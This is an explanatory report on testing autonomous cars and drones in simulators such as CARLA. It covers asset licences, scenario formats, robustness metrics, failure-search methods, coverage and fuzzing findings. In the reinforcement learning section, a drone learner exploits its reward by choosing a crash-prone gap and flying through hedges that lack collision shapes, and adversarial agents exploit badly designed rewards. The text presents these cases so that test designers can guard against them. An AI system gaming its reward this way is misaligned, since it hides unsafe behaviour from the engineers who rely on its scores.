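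The combined simulator also has smaller drawbacks. With eight sensors running, CARLA alone managed 28 frames a second on the test computer, and the combined simulator with one drone managed 20. Changing towns requires a restart, and its developers have not yet validated set-ups with more than two drones.

### Where the scenery comes from

CARLA includes free towns, vehicles, pedestrians and props such as street lights. Its Unreal 4 version has ten maps, the first of which is a small town with a river and several bridges. The Unreal 5 version started with two, a city and an open-cast mine. CARLA's developers add content gradually. The November 2023 release, for example, added a European-style heavy truck and a tool that assembles buildings from parts such as window boxes and antennas. CARLA (2023) shows examples. CARLA's *Custom assets* explains how users can add their own props.

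Epic's marketplace, now called Fab, has a much wider range of scenery, vehicles and characters, most of them made for games. According to Fab's summary of its standard licence, buyers may use these assets in any compatible tool, not only in Unreal.

Scenes can also move between simulators. OpenUSD is an open file format for 3D scenes that began at Pixar. CARLA 0.9.16 includes an exporter, contributed by Nvidia, that saves CARLA's streets and objects in this format. MattRoweEAIF reports that the exported files keep physical properties as well as shapes and textures, so a user can open a CARLA street in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. In the other direction, CARLA's developers announced in 2022 that they would connect the simulator to Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for OpenUSD content. Users can also import individual models in older formats. Zeng and colleagues imported a four-wheeled robot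 this way, and it was visible to every camera and lidar in the simulation.

### What borrowed assets do to a test

Game artists build objects to look right to a player while using as little geometry as possible. A chain-link fence, for example, may be a flat panel with a picture of wire on it, transparent between the strands. A simulated camera sees through the gaps, but a simulated lidar usually tests only whether its ray hits the panel, so it detects a solid wall. A real lidar would also detect objects behind the fence, so in simulation the driving software may miss a child there that it would have detected on a real street. Leaves cause the same problem. CARLA 0.9.16 improved the labelled images of such see-through objects, but not the lidar.

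The engine detects collisions using a separate shape, often a simple box or cylinder around the object, so a drone can crash into the empty air between a tree's branches. If the artist gave an overhead cable no collision shape, the drone can fly through it and still pass the test, which is a worse error for safety testing.

Game materials cause trouble for lidar and radar simulation because they describe how surfaces look in visible light. Lidar uses infrared, which some black car paints barely reflect. Radar returns depend on the material and the surface's exact angle. An imported truck model normally lacks this information, so testers have to measure the values or assume them. If they assume the same reflectivity for every vehicle, the simulated lidar detects a black car as easily as a white one, and running more tests won't reveal that the real sensor has difficulty detecting black cars.

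Asset libraries also cover a narrow range of places and people. A mountain landscape made for a fantasy game probably has no power lines, which are among the most dangerous obstacles for a low-flying drone. Until September 2025, CARLA's standard content had no wheelchair users, so a car could pass every pedestrian test built from it without encountering one. That month, developers from Itemis contributed a wheelchair model that works with most of the existing pedestrians. MattRoweEAIF notes that this could help keep software from mistaking wheelchair users for cyclists.

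Testers can find some of these faults with little effort by driving a car into one example of every object in the scene, then comparing the camera image, the lidar points and the collision record. Missing kinds of people and places are harder to notice, so it helps to compare the list of assets with the system's operational design domain before testing begins.

### What the licences allow

AirSim, Project AirSim and CARLA's own code are under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. CARLA's own assets are under CC-BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit to the creator. At one time, according to an older CARLA README, the team could not redistribute some pedestrian models it had made with an Adobe tool.

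Epic Games' *Unreal® Engine End User License Agreement*, as it stood in June 2026, requires a company with at least $1 million in revenue over the past year to have a paid seat for each developer who uses the engine to build internal tools, such as a private test environment. Non-commercial users are exempt, as are schools that use the engine for education.

Epic provides Unreal Engine "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. It limits its liability to $1,000 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Fab's assets come with the same disclaimer, and so does any software under the MIT licence. If a car passes a braking test in CARLA and then hits someone, the tester cannot rely on a supplier's promise that the simulation was accurate and has to produce evidence of its accuracy. Epic also once banned the use of Unreal for operating aircraft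 navigation or air traffic control, but it dropped this ban years ago, according to Epic Games' *Unreal® Engine EULA Change Log*.

The rules on AI are newer, and they are easier to break by accident because many teams use simulated images to train the networks they later test. Users may not use the engine itself as training input for generative AI, which the licence defines as technology that creates new content or helps to create it. A network that finds pedestrians in a picture creates no content, so the rule doesn't seem to apply to it.

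The rule for MetaHumans, Epic's realistic digital people, is much broader. Users may not train or test any AI with them, generative or not. On a plain reading, a tester who puts a MetaHuman on a crossing to see whether a self-driving car stops is breaking the licence. The wording on rendered images is narrower and covers only images made to replicate what MetaHuman does, so a lawyer might argue that ordinary images from a simulated camera are allowed. A safety team would do better to use other pedestrian models than to rely on that argument.

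On Fab, sellers can tag their assets "NoAI". Epic Games' *Epic Marketplace Content License Agreement* bars the use of tagged assets in developing generative AI, including in its datasets or as training input. Its definition of generative AI excludes programs that tag or classify images, so training a detector on NoAI assets appears to be allowed, but training a network that generates driving video is not. The older *Epic Content License Agreement*, which covers content from the earlier marketplace, bars the use of tagged assets as any kind of input to generative AI. A team that runs simulated footage of tagged assets through a generative model to make it look more realistic may therefore be breaking the older licence, even if it doesn't train a model.

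Researchers find these lines hard to apply. In the forum thread *Unreal Engine Marketplace Licenses Question*, someone from a research centre asked whether marketplace assets could go into a dataset for a model that predicts rather than generates. Another user thought the tag ruled this out, though the licence's definition suggests otherwise. The researcher wrote to Epic's support twice and was told both times that it could not give legal advice on specific cases. Other marketplaces have stricter rules. Since 15 May 2026, CGTrader has required buyers to have a separate enterprise agreement to train any AI on models from its site, according to its *Can my models still be licensed for AI training*.

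CARLA's own assets are the simplest choice for a team that wants to train a network and also publish its data.

### Connecting a complete driving program

Most self-driving programs consist of many smaller programs that run side by side, such as one that detects objects, one that plans a path and one that steers. ROS 2 is a widely used open-source system for exchanging messages between them. The camera program publishes its pictures under a name, and any other program can subscribe to them. If a simulator publishes its pictures under the same name, the driving program runs without changes.

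CARLA used to need a separate bridge to connect to ROS 2. Since version 0.9.16, its server has been able to send sensor data and receive driving commands through ROS 2 directly, which removes one source of delay. In the Unreal 5 version, ROS 2 support is an option that users choose when they build the simulator. Autoware, which is built on ROS 2, can connect this way. Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, has had its own bridge to CARLA since 2022.

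Every program in the driving system has to use the simulator's clock. If CARLA runs at half speed because the scene is crowded, a program that reads the computer's own clock will measure a car at 50 km/h as travelling at 25, and the test car may pull out in front of it. A forgotten clock setting in one program can therefore cause a crash unrelated to the quality of the driving software.

### Learning from a simulated expert

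In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert driver. A simulator can supply both the expert and the camera images. CARLA's autopilot, which has perfect knowledge of the traffic, can drive for days while a camera records what the network would see and the program logs the steering and braking. The network then learns to produce the same commands from the images alone.

AirSim users can collect data by pressing a record button, which saves the vehicle's position and a picture for every frame, or by writing a script that decides what to record. A separate "Computer Vision" mode has no vehicle or physics and lets a script place a camera anywhere in the scene. That mode suits training a detector but can't be used to train a drone to fly, because nothing in it responds to flight commands.

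A network trained to copy an expert driver sees few examples of how to return from the edge of the lane, because the expert stays near the middle. When the network makes a small steering error, it reaches a position that it never saw in training, makes a larger error there, and may leave the road. A simulator makes this easy to fix, because developers can let the network drive, record what the autopilot would have done at each moment, and add those actions to the training data. It would be unsafe to do this in real traffic with a human driver in place of the autopilot.

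The expert's perfect information causes another problem. If the autopilot brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the camera images show no reason to brake. The network might learn to brake for vans in general, or to ignore the example.

### Rewards, and how a drone can exploit one

In reinforcement learning, the learner has no expert to copy. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016, popularised a simple interface for this, and its successor is Gymnasium. A Gym-style environment has two main functions. "Reset" puts the vehicle back at the start and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action, advances the simulator, and returns a new observation, a reward, and whether the attempt is over.

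Zeng and colleagues sketch an example for CARLA-Air in which a drone learns to stay in a good viewing position above a moving car. The drone observes its own position, the car's position and the state of the traffic, and its action is a velocity in three dimensions. The text describes a reward for staying close to the car and at the right height, and a diagram of the example also includes collision avoidance. To check that resets work, they deleted and re-created the vehicles 357 times over three hours, and the simulator never crashed.

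A minimal reward for a drone that has to reach a goal could be:

reward = (distance before − distance after) − time − 50 × collision

Distances are in metres and time is in seconds. "Collision" is 1 if the drone hits something, which ends the flight, and 0 otherwise. The formula looks sensible, since it rewards progress and penalizes delay and crashes.

Suppose the goal is 100 metres away behind a block of flats. The drone can fly around the block in 40 seconds or through a narrow gap in 20 seconds, but one time in ten it crashes in the gap, halfway to the goal. The progress term adds up to 100 on any flight that reaches the goal, so the reward for flying around the block is 100 − 40 = 60. The reward for taking the gap is 100 − 20 = 80 when the drone gets through and 50 − 10 − 50 = −10 when it crashes, an average of 71. A learner that maximises its average reward therefore chooses the gap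 and crashes on one flight in ten.

A larger crash penalty helps only up to a point. With a penalty of 200, the learner stops flying through this gap, but it would still choose one where it crashed on 8% of flights. To rule out a gap with a 1% crash rate, the penalty has to exceed 1,960. With a penalty that large, a learner that crashes on nearly every attempt early in training may never learn to fly, because it loses far less by staying on the ground until time runs out.

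The reward formula also ignores near misses, so the drone gets no penalty for passing ten centimetres from a pedestrian's head. If a hedge has no collision shape, the drone can learn to fly through it while its reward keeps rising. Engineers therefore shouldn't use the training reward to measure safety. They need a separate rule, such as "never within two metres of a person", and have to apply it to each flight, because an average can hide the one flight in ten that hit a wall.

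## How is a safety test written, and how are failures searched for?

A safety test combines a rule, such as "never within two metres of a person", with a situation in which the software might break it, specified exactly enough for a simulator to run. Engineers usually start by describing the situation in a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses with hesitation as the car turns right". That sentence allows far more variations than anyone can simulate, so they need a method for choosing which to run.

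### From a sentence to numbers

Most testers use the three levels of detail that Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). For the hesitating pedestrian, they look like this:

- The functional scenario is the sentence itself, in plain language.
- The logical scenario gives ranges. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car does, walks 4 to 7 metres, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds.
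- The concrete scenario gives exact values. The pedestrian sets off after 10.54 seconds, walks 4.50 metres and hesitates for 2.67 seconds.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used these numbers to test Baidu's Apollo.

Menzel and colleagues separated the levels because ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, makes conflicting demands. Experts listing hazards have to discuss them in ordinary words, engineers writing technical requirements need ranges of values, and a simulator needs exact values.

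ASAM, the association that maintains the industry's scenario formats, adds an abstract level between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario states the intent in a form a computer can read. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* gives the example of an emergency vehicle that cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. Software then picks the road, the vehicle and the speeds.

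A logical scenario, which gives ranges of values, can include combinations that are unrealistic or, ASAM warns, physically impossible. In one of ASAM's examples, a car drives for 24 seconds, starts at 0 to 20 km/h, ends at 40 to 80 km/h, and covers 90 to 325 metres. A car that starts from rest, ends at 40 km/h and covers 325 metres has to average 49 km/h, so it must exceed its final speed and then brake. A tool that picks each value separately will produce many such combinations.

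### Languages for scenarios

CARLA's companion program, ScenarioRunner, sets up a scene, moves the other road users and reports the result. It comes with ready-made tests, which are described in CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*. The closest to our sentence is VehicleTurningRight, in which a cyclist suddenly rides into the path of the turning car. The car has to stop, wait for the cyclist to clear the road, and continue.

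A user can write a new test in Python or in OpenSCENARIO XML, ASAM's older format. An OpenSCENARIO XML file is a storyboard made of acts, manoeuvres and events, and each event has a trigger, the condition that starts it. For the hesitating pedestrian, one event starts the walk when the delay runs out, another stops the pedestrian after 4.50 metres, and a third restarts the walk 2.67 seconds later.

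A shared format such as OpenSCENARIO should let the same test run in different simulators, but a simulator may support only part of it. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* covers version 1.0, while ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 in May. CARLA's ScenarioRunner doesn't support the action that makes one road user reach a point at the same moment as another, which is a natural way to time a pedestrian crossing the road. It also ignores the dimensions a file gives for a vehicle, so a tester who specifies an extra-wide lorry gets CARLA's standard one.

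OpenSCENARIO DSL, ASAM's newer format, is a small programming language in which the author describes what should happen and leaves the details to software. Gamage and Gamage (2026) report in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* that a scenario takes about 20 to 50 lines in this language, compared with 150 to 300 in XML. They wrote a compiler that turns these descriptions into a behaviour tree, a branching structure of actions and conditions that the program works through at each tick. Older CARLA tools gave syntax errors on the final version 2.1 libraries. In their demonstration, a truck cuts in and brakes sharply, but the script also specifies the ego vehicle's escape manoeuvre, so the demonstration tests the compiler and not any driving software.

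When software fills in the details of a test, the result has to be checked against what was intended. Otherwise, a car can pass simply because a simulated pedestrian got stuck at the kerb. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) automates this check in a simpler simulator called CommonRoad. The tool plans the manoeuvres, uses a motion planner to drive them, and then compares the finished run with the original description. All 70 runs in the basic experiment matched, but the runs for each scenario were very similar. Varying the starting distances and other inputs made the runs more diverse, but some no longer matched the description and others timed out.

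Scenic, a research language that works with CARLA and other simulators, also attaches probabilities to the parameters. In Scenic, "with startDelay (7, 15)" means that every delay between 7 and 15 seconds is equally likely. Each run draws new values, so a program of about ten lines can produce any number of concrete tests. According to ASAM (2026), the current version of OpenSCENARIO DSL has no built-in way to attach probabilities, but users can call outside code to do it.

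### The rule that gives the verdict

The simplest rule is "no collision". OpenSCENARIO 1.0 does not define pass and fail, so CARLA's developers reuse the conditions that end a scenario to define them. Testers can check whether the car collides with something, runs a red light or stop sign, enters the wrong lane or drives on the sidewalk. They can also check the distance driven, because a car that never moves breaks none of the other rules.

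A rule that checks only for collisions gives the same result for a pass at ten centimetres as for one at ten metres. Measuring the minimum distance distinguishes the two. Time to collision also accounts for speed. It is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 10 m/s is 2 seconds from a collision. But if a car follows two metres behind a lorry at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, even though the car would crash if the lorry braked hard.

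Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. Its operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds at every moment, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at least once, optionally by a deadline. Fremont and colleagues wrote their main rule as G(dist > 2.5 m), meaning that the car always stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

Such a rule gives a number as well as a verdict. The number, called robustness and written ρ, shows by how much the run kept or broke the rule. Here are two invented runs, with one reading per second:

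| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 12.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Run A, car's speed (m/s) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Run B, car's speed (m/s) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For a "globally" rule, robustness is the smallest margin in the run. In run A, the car's closest distance is 3.3 metres, so ρ = 3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8 and the run passes. In run B, the closest distance is 2.1 metres, so ρ = 2.1 − 2.5 = −0.4 and the run fails.

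Suppose the tester also requires the car to slow below 1 m/s at some point, written F(speed < 1). For an "eventually" rule, robustness is the largest margin during the run, because the rule has to hold only once. Run A gets 1 − 0 = 1.0 and run B gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. When two rules are joined with "and", robustness is the smaller of their values, so on both rules together run A scores 0.8 and run B scores −0.4.

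Joining rules in this way compares metres with metres per second. If the tester records speed in km/h instead, run B's speed margin becomes −0.72, and the speed violation counts as worse than the distance violation. A program searching for the worst failures would then try different tests next, even though the run itself is the same. Testers can avoid this by dividing each margin by a size that matters in practice, such as one metre or 5 km/h.

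Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian, so the same robustness can mean a near miss in front of the car and a comfortable gap beside it. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian exactly at the 2.5-metre limit is therefore 0.4 metres from the bumper if in front of the car, or 1.55 metres from the door if beside it.

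### The Scenic and VerifAI procedure

Fremont and colleagues worked with LGSVL, an open simulator that its maker has since dropped. Their procedure would work the same way in CARLA.

The researchers first built a digital copy of a test track in Concord, California. They drove around the track collecting lidar, camera and position data, turned the lidar points into a 3D surface that included the road's bumps and cracks, and covered it with textures from tens of thousands of photographs.

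Next, they wrote the scenario in Scenic. They fixed the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian and gave the pedestrian a straight path and a speed of 1 m/s. Only the delay, the walking distance and the length of the hesitation varied. They chose parameters that the track's equipment could reproduce with a pedestrian dummy, so the hardware partly determined which situations they searched.

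They then used VerifAI, an open toolkit for testing systems that contain AI. For each test, VerifAI draws three values from the Scenic program, starts the simulator, and checks whether the car keeps the 2.5-metre rule. It saves the values and the robustness in a safe table if the car kept the rule, or in an error table if the car broke it. This automated search for violations is called falsification.

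About 26 of the 1,294 runs (2%) broke the rule. That share depends on the ranges Fremont and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often the car would fail on a real road. When they plotted robustness against delay and walking distance, the failures formed one main cluster, with others scattered at long delays. They concluded that a few hand-picked tests could not have revealed this pattern.

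Finally, they chose seven cases to stage on the real track: two failures, three marginal cases and two safe ones. Three of the seven show how they chose:

| Case | Delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Closest distance (m) | ρ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, failure | 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | −0.27 |
| M3, marginal | 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | +3.35 |
| S1, safe | 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | +2.95 |

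M3 was classed as marginal and S1 as safe, although M3 has the higher robustness, because neighbouring runs were also considered. M3's delay and walking distance are close to those of the failing run F1, so a small error in staging M3 could turn a pass into a failure. S1's neighbours are all safe. A robustness value describes a single run, so a high value doesn't show that slightly different runs would also pass.

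### How random sampling and learned samplers find failures

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a detailed simulation can take a minute or more per run. Random sampling is therefore slow when failures are rare. If 2% of the parameter space fails, 150 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If one case in 10,000 fails, reaching the same chance takes about 30,000 runs, or three weeks at a minute each. Random sampling is a good baseline because it requires no assumptions about where the failures are, but it spends nearly all its runs on uneventful crossings. For this reason, most research concentrates on "critical" scenarios, which are much fewer, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

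Viswanadha and colleagues compared three ways of choosing runs in CARLA, on seven scenarios that they based on a US government list of common pre-crash situations. Halton sampling spreads its points evenly and is close to random. Cross-entropy sampling divides each parameter's range into buckets and draws more often from buckets that have produced failures. Their own method, the bandit sampler, also gives credit to buckets that it has rarely tried. It picks the bucket with the highest score:

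score = share of runs that failed + √((2 / n) × ln t)

Here n is the number of runs from that bucket and t is the total number so far. Suppose that after 100 runs, 10 of the 40 runs from one bucket have failed, so it scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. Another bucket, with no failures in only 4 runs, scores 1.52, so the sampler tries it next. If the next 16 runs there also pass, its score falls to about 0.69 and the sampler returns to the first bucket.

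The bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling, which concentrates on failures it has already found. The failures from the bandit sampler were more varied than those from cross-entropy sampling. Running five copies of the simulator at once allowed 3 to 5 times as many runs in the same half hour.

Both learned samplers score each parameter separately, so they can miss combinations of values that cause failures. Suppose the car fails when the pedestrian sets off early and walks far, or sets off late and stops short. Each delay and each distance then looks equally dangerous on its own, so the sampler learns nothing from the failures.

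The rule in this experiment also affected the count. It required the vehicles' centres to stay at least 5 metres apart, and Viswanadha and colleagues treated violations as approximate collisions or near misses. But two cars passing normally in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes would also break it.

When a test has several rules, testers need to decide which violations matter most. Viswanadha and colleagues placed five other vehicles around an intersection and set one distance rule for each. When they ranked the rules by importance, the search found a scenario in which the car broke all five, compared with at most four without a ranking. When they merged the rules into one that was violated only if the car broke all five, cross-entropy sampling found no violations, presumably because breaking some of the rules no longer counted as progress.

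### Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation

Evolutionary search changes whole scenarios, so it can keep a useful combination together. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) is an open framework for this, built on CARLA. A tester starts with a few seed scenarios, each giving the car a route. Drivora alters them at random, for example by moving the points on another car's path, delaying a pedestrian or shortening a green light. It runs the new scenarios, checks them against the rules, and scores each one on a measure such as how close the car came to another vehicle. It keeps the promising ones and alters them again.

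Drivora can run scenarios in parallel, and its throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators. It connects to 12 driving systems and five published search methods, so researchers can compare them under the same conditions. Cheng and colleagues have so far shown only demonstration failures, which don't establish which method works best. Their scenario template is called OpenScenario, but it is not the ASAM format of the same name.

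This kind of search works when small changes to a scenario bring small changes in the score. Otherwise, changing a promising scenario tends to produce unpromising ones. The search also tends to collect near-copies of the same failure, which can be mistaken for separate failures until someone groups them by cause. A search that minimises distance may also reward crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause. If a simulated car follows a fixed path chosen by the search, the easiest way to reduce the distance to zero may be to have that car hit the ego vehicle from behind.

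Bayesian optimisation suits tests in which each run is slow. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of untried scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then runs a scenario where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a related method, GUARD, which uses such a model to divide the parameter space without fixed bins.

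The usual models assume that similar scenarios have similar outcomes, but driving software can break this assumption. If it switches from waiting to going when a pedestrian pauses a moment longer, robustness drops suddenly, and the model may smooth over the drop. With dozens of parameters, the model also needs so many simulation runs that it loses much of its advantage.

### Adversaries and language models

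In the methods above, the other road users mostly follow a plan that the search fixed before the run, whereas an adversarial agent reacts during it. Testers train the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the system under test fails. A simulated driver might learn, for example, to brake just as the ego vehicle looks for a gap in the next lane. This can expose failures that depend on a sequence of moves. The training takes many runs, and because the agent learns the weaknesses of one version of the software, it may need retraining after an update.

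Adversaries can also exploit a poorly designed reward, as the drone that chose the narrow gap did. If a crash earns 100 points and breaking a traffic rule loses 30, an adversary that breaks a rule by driving straight into the ego vehicle still gains 70. The tester has to rule out such behaviour and then check that the remaining behaviour resembles something a person might do.

Language models help with an earlier step, turning the sentence into code that runs. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used one to write CARLA code from descriptions of hazards. They evaluated 200 generated scenarios and reported that 94.2% of the code had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the intended meaning, and 89.3% had all the required elements. Neither 94.2% nor 89.3% of 200 is a whole number, so those two figures can't be simple counts of scenarios,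 and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Gamage and Gamage list other tools of this kind, including Text2Scenario, which uses GPT-4 to turn descriptions into OpenSCENARIO DSL scripts, and LeGEND, one of several pipelines that turn material such as crash reports into scenarios with parameters. Today's stronger coding models probably produce fewer broken scripts, but a script that runs without errors can still simulate the wrong situation, and its result then looks as valid as any other. Language models also depend on what people have written about danger, so they may repeatedly suggest the same familiar hazards. A sensible division of labour is for the model to propose the situation and its parameters, a person to check them, and a numerical search to choose the values.

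### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Any search that rewards crashes will tend towards scenarios where a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the brakes come on instantly, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. A search that can vary both speed and distance will soon find such cases and may use much of its simulation time on them.

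One remedy is to calculate the stopping distance and discard combinations in which the car can't stop in time. Another is to run a reference driver, such as a simple program with perfect information and good brakes, through the same scenario and keep only the failures that the reference driver avoids.

Both filters can remove crashes that were avoidable. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a row of parked vans, a careful driver would already have slowed to 30 km/h and could stop in 5 metres. The crash is unavoidable only if we accept 50 km/h as the starting speed. When the scenario itself sets the car's speed, as in the sample code that Chandra Shekar and Arab publish, the test covers the emergency reaction but not the earlier decision to slow down. To test that decision, the scenario should begin far enough back for the software to choose its own speed.

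### What it means to have tested enough

If a search finds no failures, the software may be good, or the search may have missed the situations in which it fails. Testers try to tell which by measuring coverage, the share of a described set of situations that the tests have reached.

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, testers declare what they want covered. They can divide a speed range of 10 to 130 km/h into 12 buckets of 10 km/h, require tests to reach each bucket a certain number of times, and combine speed with other parameters. If tests have reached three of five buckets, coverage is 60%. But ASAM's *Coverage* leaves how to calculate this percentage outside the standard, so two tools may grade the same tests differently.

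Chandra Shekar and Arab's results show how much a coverage figure depends on what is counted. They varied five parameters in CARLA: the car's speed in 7 steps, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed in 5, the approach angle in 8, the starting distance in 9, and the time of appearance in 6. After more than 1,000 scenarios, they reported 100% coverage because every step of every parameter had appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for that. The steps form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can cover at most 6.6% of them. The researchers also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as high-risk. That figure is more useful, although it depends on how they drew up the list.

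*WM-Cov* (2026) counts pairs as well as single values, on the grounds that failures often come from a combination of circumstances. Its score is

coverage = α × (single-value coverage) + (1 − α) × (pair coverage)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The five parameters above have 485 possible pairs of values, and nine runs can reach at most 90 of them, or 19%. With α at 0.5, the nine runs score 59%. With α at 0.9, they score 92%. WM-Cov also records whether each run is admissible as evidence, which gives testers a place to mark impossible or unfair scenarios.

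*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a trade-off in which smaller steps cover more of the space but require more tests. Halving the step size for five parameters multiplies the number of combinations by 32. Large steps are safe only if behaviour changes smoothly between them. If Fremont and colleagues had used 2-second steps for the delay and 1-metre steps for the walk, and had ignored the length of the hesitation, F1 and M3 would have fallen into the same box. A tester who ran only M3 would then have marked the box as covered and missed the failure in F1.

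A coverage score doesn't reflect parameters that nobody listed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that testers who choose routes at random are unlikely to test roundabouts enough. A coverage measure without road types would not reveal this gap.

Testers can find missing situations by comparing simulated traffic with real traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* represents each scene as a network of vehicles, with links for relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 common patterns by hand and looked for them in 17,000 scenes recorded in US cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA. A pattern in which a vehicle pulls out of a lane at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the CARLA ones. Simple following was more common in CARLA, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Their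 own script generated the CARLA traffic largely at random, so the gap is due more to the script than to the simulator's limits, and a tester could write scenarios to fill it.

The reported overall coverage of 62% measures how much of the traffic the 18 patterns describe. None of the patterns includes a pedestrian, so adding any number of hesitating pedestrians to the tests would not improve the match.

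Viswanadha and colleagues use the word in another sense, to mean how precisely the runs estimate the chance that a random scenario fails. Running five simulators in parallel narrowed the estimate to between 44% and 61% of its width with one simulator. This measure improves with more runs, whatever situations the scenario describes.

ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), a standard for cars that drive themselves under at least some conditions, includes coverage among its criteria for evaluating test cases. However, participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. One described continually adding scenarios from road recordings and generators, and sorting them by environment and driving conditions.

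## What have simulated tests shown about driving and flying software?

Simulated tests have found serious faults in all the well-known open driving programs. In these tests, the programs have pulled out in front of traffic, clipped obstacles with the corner of the bumper and driven into a wall with a picture of a road on it. There is much less published evidence on drones. Each finding applies only to the software version and simulator tested, and some apparent failures are faults in the simulator or the scoring.

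### Fuzzing Apollo and Autoware

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies have widely adopted both Apollo and Autoware. Both are open source, so researchers can look for the cause of a crash as well as observe it.

Many simulated tests of driving and flying software have used fuzzing, a technique from software security in which one program feeds another many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. In driving tests, the input is a traffic scenario. AV-Fuzzer (2020) tested Apollo in the LGSVL simulator by changing the speeds and manoeuvres of two nearby cars. It found five kinds of crash, including ones where Apollo hit a car that cut in, ran into the back of a car that braked suddenly, or mistook two adjacent cars for one. It looked only for collisions between vehicles, so it could not have detected other failures, such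 as running a red light.

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA to test Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simple driving program that comes with the simulator. Its fuzzer varied the route, the weather, the other road users and slippery patches on the road, then checked each run for collisions, traffic offences and cars that got stuck. If it found none, it scored how recklessly the car had driven, for example how hard it had accelerated, and used the score to choose what to change next.

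The campaign found 34 bugs, 33 of them new (17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA). Developers had confirmed 10 of the 34 when the paper appeared, 8 in Autoware and 2 in CARLA.

Kim and colleagues replayed each failure and checked the sensors, perception, planning and control in turn, which makes their results more convincing than a list of crashes. In one case Autoware measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car and then treated the car as a single point, so on a turn the edge of its bumper hit the obstacle. The crash happened only if the obstacle stood between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting point. Behavior Agent had a cruder fault. It looked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it drove into cars in the lane it was turning into. Mistakes like these are in the program's geometry and logic, so a real car running the same code would make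 them too, however artificial CARLA's pictures look.

Other bugs on the list matter less. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle and stopped permanently. Its developers confirmed the bug, but it occurred only on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and Baldwin Street in New Zealand, often called the steepest street in the world, slopes at about 19. In four of the bugs, the software did not try to dodge a vehicle that hit the car from behind or from the side. That is a missing feature, and many human drivers would not have dodged either.

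The three CARLA bugs show why testers have to diagnose each failure. In one run, the car failed to follow a left turn and crashed into a building. Autoware had commanded more and more left steering, but the simulator had not applied the commands properly. A tester who saw only that the test had failed would have blamed Autoware.

Once developers have fixed a bug, they need tests that would catch it if it came back. Re-running the original crash isn't enough, because a small change elsewhere in the software may avoid that crash without removing its cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one failure found by fuzzing, identifies its cause, and has a language model propose variations that should preserve it, such as different weather or other positions for the cars. Fixed rules turn the proposals into DriveFuzz scenarios, and a person reviews whether they preserve the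 cause.

### Four autopilots at the moment of decision

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots that come with CARLA and LGSVL in four situations where a car must decide when to go: merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at a traffic light.

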